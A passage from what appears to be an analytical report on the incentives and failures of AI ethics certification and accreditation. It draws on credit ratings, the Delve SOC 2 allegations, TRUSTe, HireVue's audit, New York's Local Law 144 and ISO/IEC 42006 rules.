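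AI certification depends more on the assessor's judgment than vehicle emissions testing does. An emissions inspector has a reading from the car's computer, and a mechanic who clears fault codes to pass a polluting car knows that it is cheating. Someone applying IEEE's criteria has to decide whether patients can challenge a ranking "effectively", and can be lenient in good faith. If leniency grows where results are easier to influence, AI ethics certification should be more vulnerable to it than emissions testing, although the New York figures can't be used to estimate how much more.

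### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies resemble AI certifiers because the companies they rate pay them. Moody's and S&P dominated the business until Fitch grew into a major competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that the two older agencies' ratings rose as Fitch grew. The ratings also became less correlated with the yields investors demanded on the bonds, and worse at predicting defaults.

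Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the question with controls for this kind of confounding, so the case against competition shouldn't rest on Becker and Milbourn's result alone.

Bolton and colleagues review several other studies, mostly of the complex mortgage investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. One found that an agency that gave an issuer a higher rating was more likely to get that issuer's next deal. Another found that mortgage securities from large issuers, whose business was worth more to the agencies, lost more value than those from small issuers. A third found that agencies often adjusted the results of their own risk models before announcing a rating. Nearly all the adjustments favoured the issuer, and larger ones were associated with more downgrades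 later.

The evidence on shopping is more mixed. Two studies found that investments rated by a single agency were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had hidden a worse rating from another agency. A third study, on a different type of investment, found no such pattern.

Investors can eventually compare credit ratings with actual defaults, but AI buyers have no similar record to compare with an ethics certification, so a lenient certifier could go unnoticed for longer than a lenient rating agency.

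### How AI certifiers earn their money

No equivalent study exists for AI certifiers, but many publicly describe their business arrangements. These arrangements show what incentives a certifier has, though they aren't evidence that it has passed applicants it should have refused.

A certifier can sell verification as part of a membership. The Responsible AI Institute describes TrustX as "independent, standards-aligned verification", but includes it in its two higher-priced membership tiers. If the institute refused to verify an important member's AI agent, it would risk losing the whole membership fee and any sponsorship, which could be worth much more than the fee for a single assessment. But the member has already paid for the year, so the institute earns nothing extra by passing one more agent. The pressure to pass agents would be strongest when the membership is due for renewal.

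ECI charges its fee before it makes a decision. In the credit rating model, paying in advance removes the reward for inflating a result, but it also removes the reward for being careful, because an agency that already has its money can save time by doing less work. Applicants can also still shop around for a lenient certifier when fees are paid in advance.

The advice that TrustArc, ECI and the Alliance for Audited Media give applicants probably does more good than a refusal alone. But the certifier may later have to judge whether its own advice worked, and admit a mistake if it didn't. The conflict of interest is greater if the certifier charges extra for the advice, because it then has more revenue to protect. Credit rating agencies sold similar services, including assessments before the official rating, until the US Securities and Exchange Commission banned them from consulting on ratings.

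Referral agreements create a less obvious incentive. In May 2026, AIQA Global (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with SecureSky, a cybersecurity company. AIQA can refer clients to SecureSky when an assessment reveals security problems, and the two companies will publish and run educational programmes together. The announcement doesn't mention a referral fee. It sets out safeguards, including separate assessment methods, contracts and reports, and states that AIQA's assessments are not endorsements of anyone else's services. But in the same announcement, Chase Malackowski said clients had been asking where to find security guidance they could trust and that "SecureSky is that resource".

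The agreement could make AIQA stricter or more lenient. Finding more security problems would produce more referrals, which favours strictness in the first assessment. But once SecureSky has fixed the problems, a low score would reflect badly on AIQA's partner. AIQA also gains if SecureSky recommends the score to its clients, and SecureSky has less reason to do so if those clients are unhappy with their results. Separate contracts reduce these pressures but don't remove them, because each company still benefits from the other's goodwill.

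Ocean Tomo recommends AIQA's score, and the two are currently connected. Shashoua reports that James Malackowski, AIQA's chairman, is also chief intellectual property officer at J.S. Held, Ocean Tomo's parent company. Readers of the recommendation should know about this connection, although Ocean Tomo may sincerely think the score is good. AIQA's planned "shadow" ratings would reduce its dependence on applicants, but a company with a poor shadow rating might pay for a full assessment in the hope of a better one.

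Individual assessors licensed by IEEE pay an annual fee and need clients to earn it back. An assessor with five equally valuable clients would lose a fifth of their income if one left, while a large audit firm would lose very little. The pressure to keep clients matters most for the "assessed with" logo, which may involve no second reviewer.

### What might keep a certifier strict

Certifiers can reasonably reply to much of this that nobody will pay for a mark that has lost its credibility. A large firm such as Schellman, which audits companies against many standards, could lose far more from a scandal than it earns from one AI client. In the payoff table, a firm with $50 million to lose should refuse a weak applicant even if the chance of exposure is only 0.2%. A scandal can even destroy the whole firm, as the Enron scandal did to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen.

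For reputation to discourage leniency, failures must become public, people must be able to trace them to a bad assessment, and customers must then stop trusting the mark. Reputation is a weaker check on a new company with one product and little reputation to lose, which fits the behaviour of the new inspection stations in New York. Rating agencies also had valuable reputations, and Bolton and colleagues note that none of them suffered Arthur Andersen's fate after the financial crisis.

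Competition can even reward honesty under the right conditions. In an earlier model of banks that advise customers on which products to buy, the same economists found that competition made the banks less likely to oversell, because each had to distinguish its products from its rivals'. An AI certifier could likewise compete by being strict, but only if customers could see that it was.

Repeat business gives a certifier a reason to be strict if the repeat customer is the one who relies on the certificate. A hospital group that requires the same certificate from every vendor can stop requiring it after a few bad experiences, and the certifier would lose all those vendors at once. But in most of this market the repeat customer is the applicant, and in New York the hope of repeat business was the reason to be lenient.

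Professional liability could make certifiers careful even when customers are inattentive, but only if people who relied on the mark can sue and the damages are large compared with the fees. If a contract limited the certifier's liability to the $60,000 it had received, the threat of a claim could never outweigh the fees, however likely the claim was. Rating agencies won most of the cases against them, partly by arguing that their ratings were free speech and that they had issued extensive disclaimers. AIQA Global also states in a disclaimer that its scores are not legal or investment advice and do not "constitute regulatory compliance". This is an honest description of what a score can do, but it also reduces the grounds for a lawsuit.

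A non-profit certifier has no owners who would profit from extra certificates. The public seems to value this, since Blösser and Weihrauch found average approval of 4.63 for the government and non-governmental organisations together, against 4.18 for commercial certifiers and self-declaration. But a non-profit still has salaries to pay and may want to grow. Bennett and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that non-profit liver transplant centres facing competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to get them priority for organs. Non-profit status protects better against leniency when most of the certifier's money comes from grants, or from members who depend on the marks being accurate.

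An insurer that pays for failures has the strongest reason to certify strictly, which is the idea behind AIUC-1. Suppose an insurer would earn $60,000 in certification fees and $30,000 in premiums from a weak applicant that has a 10% chance of making a $1 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000, more than the $90,000 in revenue, so the insurer should refuse the applicant. The insurer also doesn't have to wait for a journalist or regulator to discover a failure, because the client will report it to get paid.

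This works only for losses that the insurer bears. If it passes most of the risk to another company, or the policy has a low limit, a lenient decision costs it little. An insurer could also accept a weak applicant at a higher premium, which would be fair to the applicant, but a hospital wouldn't learn from it that the software was risky. If the software ranks some patients too low and none of them finds out, nobody will make a claim.

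## Cases in which certification failed

The cases below, from information security, website privacy, recruitment and a clothing factory, show how certificates go wrong in practice. Only the recruitment cases involve AI, but all the cases depended on kinds of parties that AI certification also relies on, such as outside auditors, licensed assessors and companies that describe their own results.

### Delve's security reports

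Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 by MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, sells software that helps companies get through security audits. Many of its clients wanted a SOC 2 report to show their customers. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

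In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email claiming that the company had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports, and had written the reports itself. A former client then compared the leaked files with help from people at other client companies. Writing in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), the former client accused the company of "fake compliance as a service".

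Most of the evidence comes from a text search that anyone with the files could repeat. The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II.

| Text found in the leaked reports | Reports containing it |
|---|---|
| An identical sentence about scanning devices for security problems | 493 of 494 |
| An identical grammatical mistake about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" | 492 of 494 |
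| A conclusion that the response to security incidents could not be tested because none had occurred, with the same word missing | 259 of 259 Type II |
| A conclusion that communication about changes in key staff could not be tested because there had been none | 259 of 259 Type II |
| A conclusion about cyber incidents, given as the result for a control on cyber insurance | 259 of 259 Type II |

A fourth control, for deleting departing customers' data, had also gone untested in every Type II report, supposedly because no customer had left.

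The shared sentences in the first two rows are weak evidence of fraud, since companies that buy the same software often adopt the same policies. The test results are harder to explain. Suppose each company had a 95% chance of getting through the audit period without a significant change in key staff, which is generous for young companies. The chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95^259, or less than two in a million. At 99% each, it would be about 7%. This calculation assumes the companies are independent, which isn't entirely true, but copying is a much more likely explanation than luck.

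DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and overall verdict, even though the client had not yet filled in its description, network diagram or signature.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues reports. Delve says that it gives auditors access to the evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It says that the templates come from the auditors, and that overlapping language is normal because most companies use standard sets of controls. It also says that its pre-filled board minutes and policies are only starting points for customers to revise.

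This explains the shared policies better than the shared results. Still, an auditor could replace a pre-written conclusion after doing the tests, so the leaked drafts alone can't show what the auditors did. The signed reports are better evidence. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the same template without independent verification, while Delve maintains that the firms did their own work.

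The founders' position shifted somewhat in April 2026. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve offered active customers free re-audits and penetration tests (simulated attacks to find weaknesses), removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik still denied the main allegations, saying that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, taken its data and used it in a smear campaign with fabricated claims and selective screenshots.

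The data could be accurate even if it was stolen. Kaushik had told clients in December that a document with links to draft audit reports had been publicly visible, though Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* notes that he also assured them their reports were still valid. Halting the automation is a sensible response to doubts about the auditors' independence and doesn't amount to admitting fraud.

*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), published in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reported on 9 April that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, had removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The article reported no criminal charge or court ruling, and an investor's private decision to remove Delve does not establish that the allegations are true.

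### What Delve's clients and their customers could see

DeepDelver's account of being a Delve client also describes the client's own conduct. Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then lowered the price to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 certification and a penetration test, after the client mentioned a competitor. The client's staff knew that the policies they adopted were inaccurate but had no time to rewrite them. A public "trust page" listed security measures before the company had done any of the work. When a prospective customer sent a questionnaire, Delve's software answered about 70% of it, partly from the inaccurate policies. The company realised that some of the answers were false but, in DeepDelver's words, "kept our mouths shut".

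Some prospective customers marked the requirement as met without reading the report. Others found the problem when they asked for the penetration test and latest risk assessment behind the report. The company couldn't honestly provide them and lost several deals. This is one former client's anonymous account, but it reflects badly on the client.

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certifications are flawed, the clients that relied on them may be liable. DeepDelver adds that some clients handle American health records and must meet separate legal requirements regardless of the findings in a SOC 2 report.

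Faulty paperwork doesn't necessarily mean bad security. Scape, a Delve customer, made this distinction in *Our response to the Delve compliance report*. It told its own customers that its controls existed and that the open question was whether Delve had verified them properly. It planned a new independent review. It also pointed out that its audit firm, Accorp Partners, was peer-reviewed, meaning that other accountants had examined its work under a programme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). DeepDelver names Accorp as one of two firms that handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients.

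A peer reviewer who read only one of the reports might have missed the copying, which becomes visible only when several are compared. In May 2026 the AICPA told its reviewers to make such comparisons, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If a firm's timetables look unreasonably short, or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may select about five SOC 2 audits led by different partners and compare their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Identical ones suggest that the firm hasn't tailored its work to each client, as professional standards require. From June, AICPA staff planned to contact the lead reviewer early in each review of a firm that does SOC 2 audits.

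The guidance doesn't name Delve, and the AICPA had been worried about "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports since at least February, before DeepDelver's article appeared. Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* describes a more direct notice, in which the AICPA responded to allegations about a compliance vendor. The AICPA promised action against any members who had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or had not enrolled in peer review. Lema AI, which sells software for checking suppliers, also argues that a new audit firm can operate for some time before its first peer review.

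All 575 leaked files concerned security. They included the SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for ISO 27001, but no forms for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Delve lists an ISO 42001 report among its own compliance documents, but the leak is not evidence about that report or anyone's AI certificate. If the allegations are true, the company that prepared clients for audits was not properly separated from the auditors who judged the results.

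### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe started in 1997 as a non-profit that let websites display a privacy seal if they met its criteria. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether the seal indicated a trustworthy site, using data that SiteAdvisor, a web safety company, had collected by early 2006. SiteAdvisor's software visited sites, downloaded their programs and signed up with new email addresses to see which sites led to spyware or spam.

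By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of popular sites without one. Certified sites were about twice as likely to be untrustworthy, but the difference was only 2.9 percentage points, and most certified sites were trustworthy.

Edelman also compared certified sites with other complex commercial sites, in case they misbehaved more only because they were bigger and more commercial. A significant difference remained. He attributed it to adverse selection, in which a seal attracts the applicants that need it most. A well-known shop gains little from a privacy seal because people already trust it, while a site that plans to spam its visitors gains a lot. A certifier that checked applicants thoroughly would turn many of the bad ones away. Sites with a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau's online programme, which had stricter entry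 requirements, did slightly better than average, so the problem wasn't inevitable.

Edelman's measure didn't directly test TRUSTe's criteria, because a site can publish an accurate privacy policy, follow it and still offer unpleasant software. Edelman also advised SiteAdvisor, whose data he used. But TRUSTe sold the seal as a sign of trustworthiness, and visitors were unlikely to distinguish between a site that followed its privacy policy and one that was trustworthy in general. The study remains a rare attempt to check the holders of a commercial mark against independent evidence of their behaviour.

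TRUSTe, whose seal recipients Edelman studied, had told the public that it recertified companies every year. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its reviews. It said the missed reviews were fewer than one in ten of those due and involved clients on multi-year contracts.

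Leaving even one in ten clients unreviewed matters if one of them has changed its practices. A company could start selling its visitors' data the week after its first assessment and keep the seal, and the public register would still correctly show that TRUSTe had certified it. Visitors could not tell from the seal whether a site's review was current or two years late.

TRUSTe settled again in 2017, paying $100,000 to resolve claims by New York's attorney general that it had failed to check properly for tracking technology on children's websites it had certified. It renamed itself TrustArc the same year, keeping TRUSTe as the name of the seal.

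The TRUSTe seal now also goes to companies that pass TrustArc's Responsible AI assessment. Besides the status page and random website checks described earlier, the service includes an assessment record that clients can consult and a dispute resolution service for privacy complaints. These improve on a static logo. The service also includes an annual review, but TRUSTe had promised that before, and TrustArc's page for AI clients gives no figures for reviews due and completed. Those figures would have revealed the earlier failure. Nobody has repeated Edelman's comparison for the AI seal, so his result isn't evidence against its current holders.

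### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to interview and assess job applicants by video. For several years the software also analysed applicants' facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the FTC that HireVue's practices were unfair and deceptive.

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, and published the findings of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), mathematician Cathy O'Neil's firm. HireVue quoted the audit's conclusion that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue hadn't bought a certification mark, but it used the audit much as other companies use one.

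Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected to how HireVue had presented it. ORCAA had examined only one use, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The audit did not cover the facial analysis that had caused most of the controversy, or the assessments that HireVue built for particular employers from data on their existing staff. A reader of the press release could easily have thought the audit cleared HireVue's products in general. Anyone who wanted to check had to accept restrictive terms before downloading the report.

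ORCAA may have done good work on the question it was asked. A narrow audit can go deeper than a broad one, and HireVue did more than most of its competitors by commissioning an outsider and letting people see the report at all. HireVue also had a reasonable argument for leaving out facial analysis. It was withdrawing the feature, so an audit of it would have been of limited use to future customers, though it would have mattered to people the old software had already rejected.

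The problem arose after the assessment, when the audited company summarised the auditor's findings for everyone else. Stricter testing by ORCAA wouldn't have fixed that, but requiring the company to state the audit's scope in the same sentence as the result might have.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to deal with this kind of problem by law. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results online and notify candidates who live in the city. The law forces employers to buy a standard assessment and publish the outcome, as many critics of voluntary marks would like, though it doesn't create a certificate.

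The main calculation is simple. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, the auditor works out an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50, or 0.70. For a tool that gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it may face claims under other laws.

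*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit summaries and notices to candidates, as a job applicant might. They found 18 summaries and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some employers probably used no automated tool. The law also applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool falls outside the law if a recruiter takes its score into account but gives other factors at least as much weight. The employer decides whether its own tool is covered and doesn't have to publish its reasons. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking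 the law, is exempt or has interpreted the rules in its own favour.

Employers had reasons to interpret them that way. Posting a low ratio gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation of Local Law 144 is at most $500. Fines for later violations can reach $1,500 each and accumulate daily, but only if the city detects the violations.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city had been detecting non-compliance. The department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters of these never reached the right department.

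Candidates usually don't know that software ranked their applications, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most problems. The auditors' independence did little good in the many cases where an employer could decide that it needed no audit, or could leave the result unpublished with little risk that anyone would object.

### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Many couldn't get out because windows had bars and exits were locked. About three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a social standard that covers health and safety, among other areas.

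Several organisations were involved in that certification. Social Accountability International, a non-profit in New York, owned the standard, and its accreditation affiliate approved the certification bodies. One of them, the Italian company RINA, issued the certificate, but a local subcontractor, Renaissance Inspection and Certification Agency, had inspected the factory. A European buyer saw the names of an international standard and a large Italian certifier, but had to rely on inspectors it had probably never heard of.

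The fire may have had nothing to do with the factory's management. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of arson, which prosecutors linked to extortion. RINA has denied responsibility. But the health and safety part of an audit should establish whether people can escape from a fire, whoever starts it. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, reconstructed the fire for lawyers working with the victims' families and concluded that proper safety measures could have saved many lives.

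An inspector can find a barred window or a missing fire exit without a difficult statistical test. Managers may have unlocked the doors for the inspection and locked them again afterwards. An announced visit would miss this, but workers would know about it and could say so in a private interview. The bars and the shortage of exits would have been harder to hide.

The families had little success holding anyone to account. KiK, the German discount retailer that was the factory's main customer, agreed in 2016 to pay more than $5 million in compensation. A German court dismissed a separate claim against KiK in 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had passed. Survivors and campaign groups also complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Mediation produced a draft settlement, but RINA declined to sign it.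 If a certifier stands to lose so little after a disaster that killed more than 250 people, the payoff model may overstate the expected loss from a scandal.

### Which failures carry over to AI ethics marks

Copied assessments are probably the most direct threat to AI management-system certificates. Auditors of ISO/IEC 42001 rely heavily on policies, risk assessments and minutes, the kinds of document that Delve supplied in advance. These documents are also harder to verify than technical controls. A security auditor can check whether a laptop's disk is encrypted, but to check a vendor's claim that managers considered how its software could affect patients, an auditor has to find out whether a discussion took place and whether it was any good. A language model can also word every file differently, so reviewers could no longer detect copying by searching for repeated sentences and would have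 to compare what each auditor tested and found.

Missed reviews like TRUSTe's would do more harm in AI than they did in web privacy, because a vendor may replace the model behind its software several times between annual reviews, whereas a privacy policy may stay the same for years. HireVue's problem applies to AI certification in almost the same form, because a company with one certified product or process will always be tempted to describe itself as certified. This has already happened in broad announcements about AI marks, including the one about Vienna's email sorter.

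Only some AI ethics certification schemes have the long chains of responsibility found in these cases. IEEE licenses individual assessors and AIUC relies on separate audit firms, so customers see a well-known name but depend on the work of a less familiar person or firm. A scheme owner that does its own assessments, such as ECI, avoids this problem but has nobody else to catch its mistakes.

Local Law 144 is a poor guide to voluntary marks in one respect. Its main weakness was that employers did not publish required audits, whereas a company that has paid for a mark is keen to show it. In the voluntary market, failures stay hidden because a company can keep quiet about a failed assessment and breaks no law by having no mark. The New York results are more relevant to proposals for compulsory AI audits, which would need clear rules on who is covered and an inspector who doesn't wait for complaints.

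Edelman's figures don't apply to AI certification either. They describe websites in 2006 under one lenient programme, and there is no evidence yet that companies with AI marks behave worse than companies without them. The mechanism could still operate wherever a badge is cheap and customers can't tell it from one with demanding requirements. SiteAdvisor could test hundreds of thousands of websites automatically because spam and spyware are easy to recognise. Outsiders usually can't access a hospital's patient-ranking software to run a similar test.

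The Karachi fire was also more visible than most AI failures. People knew within hours that something had gone badly wrong, and journalists soon found the certificate. Unfair rankings by an AI system used in many hospitals could look like ordinary bad luck at each one.

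## How accreditation checks the certifiers

A hospital that can't judge a vendor's software usually can't judge the vendor's certifier either. Accreditation is meant to help by having an accreditation body examine the certifier, much as the certifier examines the vendor. Besides ANAB, the most important accreditation bodies here are the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the International Accreditation Service (IAS), an American rival of ANAB.

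### From application to withdrawal

A certifier applies for accreditation one standard at a time. ANAB publishes each applicant's name, standard and application date, and replies to every public comment it receives within 30 days of that date. TÜV SÜD America, for instance, has one application pending for medical devices and another for ISO/IEC 42001, because competence in one field doesn't prove competence in the other.

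The accreditation body then reviews the certifier's documents. NABCB, the Indian accreditation body, uses a form that lists every requirement. The certifier writes which of its procedures meets each one, and an assessor marks the answer yes or no and adds comments. The form has space for two rounds of responses, so the certifier can fix a weak procedure before NABCB decides on its application.

Assessors then visit the certifier's office to see whether it follows those procedures. They might pull the file of a client that passed and check who audited it, how long the audit took and who made the decision. They also watch a real audit, which is called a witnessed assessment. UKAS did this in Britain, the United States, China and India while developing its ISO/IEC 42001 programme. Watching an audit is the best way to catch an auditor who knows a lot about management systems but very little about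 AI. But auditors probably take more care when watched, and the accreditation body sees only a few of a certifier's audits.

After granting accreditation, the accreditation body keeps checking the certifier through further visits and witnessed audits, and it can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Getting accredited can be slow. ControlCase, an American certifier, applied to ANAB for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in March 2025 and was still on the list of applicants in late September 2026, though the list doesn't show which side caused the delay.

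Different standards govern the different organisations involved:

- ISO/IEC 17011 sets the rules for accreditation bodies.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for certifiers of management systems.
- ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for certifiers of products, processes and services.
- ISO/IEC 17024 sets the rules for certifiers of people. TRECCERT, for example, holds ANAB accreditation under it for certifying ISO/IEC 42001 auditors and the staff who put the standard into practice.

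### Who may audit an AI management system

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to every kind of management system, from food safety to energy use. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. NABCB's form reproduces both sets of rules clause by clause.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, an auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. The auditor must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have recently audited other management systems for at least ten days or in at least three audits. Each auditor must understand AI, but the team can share the more specialised knowledge, such as language processing or AI in healthcare.

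Somebody who spent one year working on software that reads invoices could qualify to audit the vendor of a hospital's patient-ranking software, as long as a colleague on the team knew about healthcare. The standard sets a more demanding test for the team as a whole. If there are signs that a client's AI has seriously harmed people, the auditors must be able to trace those signs to the part of the management system that failed.

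The rules for team leaders are looser for now. Team leaders should have gained their experience of leading audits on ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 information security audits can count instead. Some exception was unavoidable, since hardly anyone had audited an AI management system when the standard came out. But a certificate issued in 2026 may therefore rest on the judgement of someone who had previously led only security audits.

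The people who review the audit report have to meet the same criteria as the auditors, and whoever decides on the certificate can't have taken part in the audit. Every ISO/IEC 42001 client therefore gets a second opinion, which IEEE's registry route may not provide.

### How long an audit takes

A certifier could attract clients by offering a shorter, cheaper audit. ISO/IEC 42006 limits this by making certifiers calculate the audit time from a mandatory annex and forbidding them to cut the total. *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from Sensiba, an American accounting firm that issues these certificates, gives the number of auditor days, which depends on how many people work on AI and on the company's role. One such role is producer, which Sensiba describes as a company responsible for an AI product from design to deployment.

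| People working on AI | Producer | Developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

If the hospital's vendor has 20 people working on AI and counts as a producer, its audit should take about seven auditor days, including writing the report, or three and a half days for a team of two. That is enough to interview most of the staff and follow several complaints through the vendor's records, but it would leave little time for independent tests of the software. A producer with 175 people gets 13 auditor days, or about 36 minutes per person.

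Certifiers start from headcount when they set the number of audit days, so a small firm whose software ranks emergency patients starts with the same number as an equally small one whose software recommends films. They must also consider the client's complexity and the risks of its products, and record their reasons for the time they set. An accreditation body can check those reasons later, but customers normally don't see them.

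### What a certifier may not do for its clients

TrustArc, ECI and the Alliance for Audited Media all tell applicants how to close the gaps they find, but an accredited certifier of AI management systems isn't allowed to. Its auditors can report, for example, that a vendor has no record of investigating unfair rankings. They can also point out opportunities for improvement, but they can't recommend a specific solution or suggest what caused the problem. A small vendor may therefore also have to pay a consultant.

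The ban also stops a certifier from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for information security, data protection or risk, and from carrying out their internal audits under another name such as "inspection". It may teach public courses if it gives only generic information. If a consultancy with ties to the certifier has advised a vendor, the certifier usually waits two years before certifying that vendor. A certifier must also object if a consultancy suggests that using that certifier would make certification easier, faster or cheaper.

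Some of these rules address failures described earlier. At Ali Enterprises, RINA issued a certificate after a local subcontractor inspected the factory. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from outsourcing audits to another organisation, although they can still hire individual auditors on contract. Applicants must also disclose who advised them on their management system, which would reveal the involvement of a company like Delve. But the two-year wait applies only if the adviser and the certifier have a relationship, and the two may disagree about what counts as one.

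Another rule requires the client to tell the certifier, before the audit, about any relevant material it won't show, such as source code or raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can do a proper audit without that material. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client gives access.

Certifiers need insurance or something equivalent, with cover in proportion to the client's turnover, so it could be considerably larger than the audit fee. But it covers the certifier's failures in auditing the management system and is expressly not product liability insurance, so a patient harmed by a bad ranking couldn't count on it.

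Under accreditation, the applicant still chooses and pays its certifier. The certifier has to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality, but the rules reproduced by NABCB don't limit how much of its income can come from one client. The client also learns the auditors' names in advance, can object to them, and agrees on the audit dates with the certifier. The certifier can visit unannounced, mainly to follow up on complaints, changes or a suspension.

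### How many certifiers and certificates there are

The Dutch accreditation body, Raad voor Accreditatie, accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). UKAS accredited BSI about a year later, as the first certifier under UKAS's own scheme. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, dates this to January 2026, but BSI (2025) announced it on 17 November 2025. *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026), a notice from the British testing association BMTA, calls it the "world's first" accreditation for the standard, but the Dutch accreditation came earlier.

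UKAS named seven certifiers in the first group of its pilot, with twelve more to follow. At least two others from the first group, LRQA and ISOQAR, are now accredited. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports ISOQAR's accreditation. The pilot is over, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* directs readers to an online list of accredited certifiers.

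ANAB's programme includes more certifiers. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* advertises the company as the first certifier ANAB accredited for the standard. Sensiba, Perry Johnson Registrars, DEKRA (2025), DQS (2026) and BSI (2026) have announced the same accreditation, bringing the total to at least six. ControlCase, TÜV SÜD America, CBIZ and the Taiwanese firm ARES were awaiting accreditation in September 2026. Accountancy firms also continue to become certifiers. O'Bannon's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported the accreditation of one such firm, Aprio, in July.

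The ISO Survey, a regular worldwide count of certificates, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition. It counts only certificates from accredited certifiers. Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies, reports in its notice *ISO Survey 2025* that more than 3.28 million certificates were valid at the end of 2025 across all the standards in the survey. The three largest standards, for quality, the environment and safety at work, account for 2.95 million. That leaves about 330,000 for all the others, including ISO/IEC 42001. The AI standard must account for only a small part of these, because several of its certifiers were accredited only weeks before the count or after it.

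The number could grow quickly. In 2020, two years after the workplace safety standard ISO 45001 was published, certificates for it increased by 392%, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey results published*.

### What ANAB's registers show

ANAB publishes every withdrawal of a management-system accreditation with a date and a short reason. Its register of withdrawals has 78 entries between January 2020 and July 2026.

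| Stated reason | Entries |
|---|---|
| Voluntary | 62 |
| Voluntary, following an acquisition | 10 |
| The accredited programme itself ended | 3 |
| Scheme requirement | 1 |
| ANAB's decision to stop work in Russia and Belarus | 1 |
| Financial/nonconforming | 1 |

Seventy-two of the 78 are voluntary, and only one reason mentions a certifier's failure to meet the requirements. That certifier, Graybie, had held its accreditation for just over two years.

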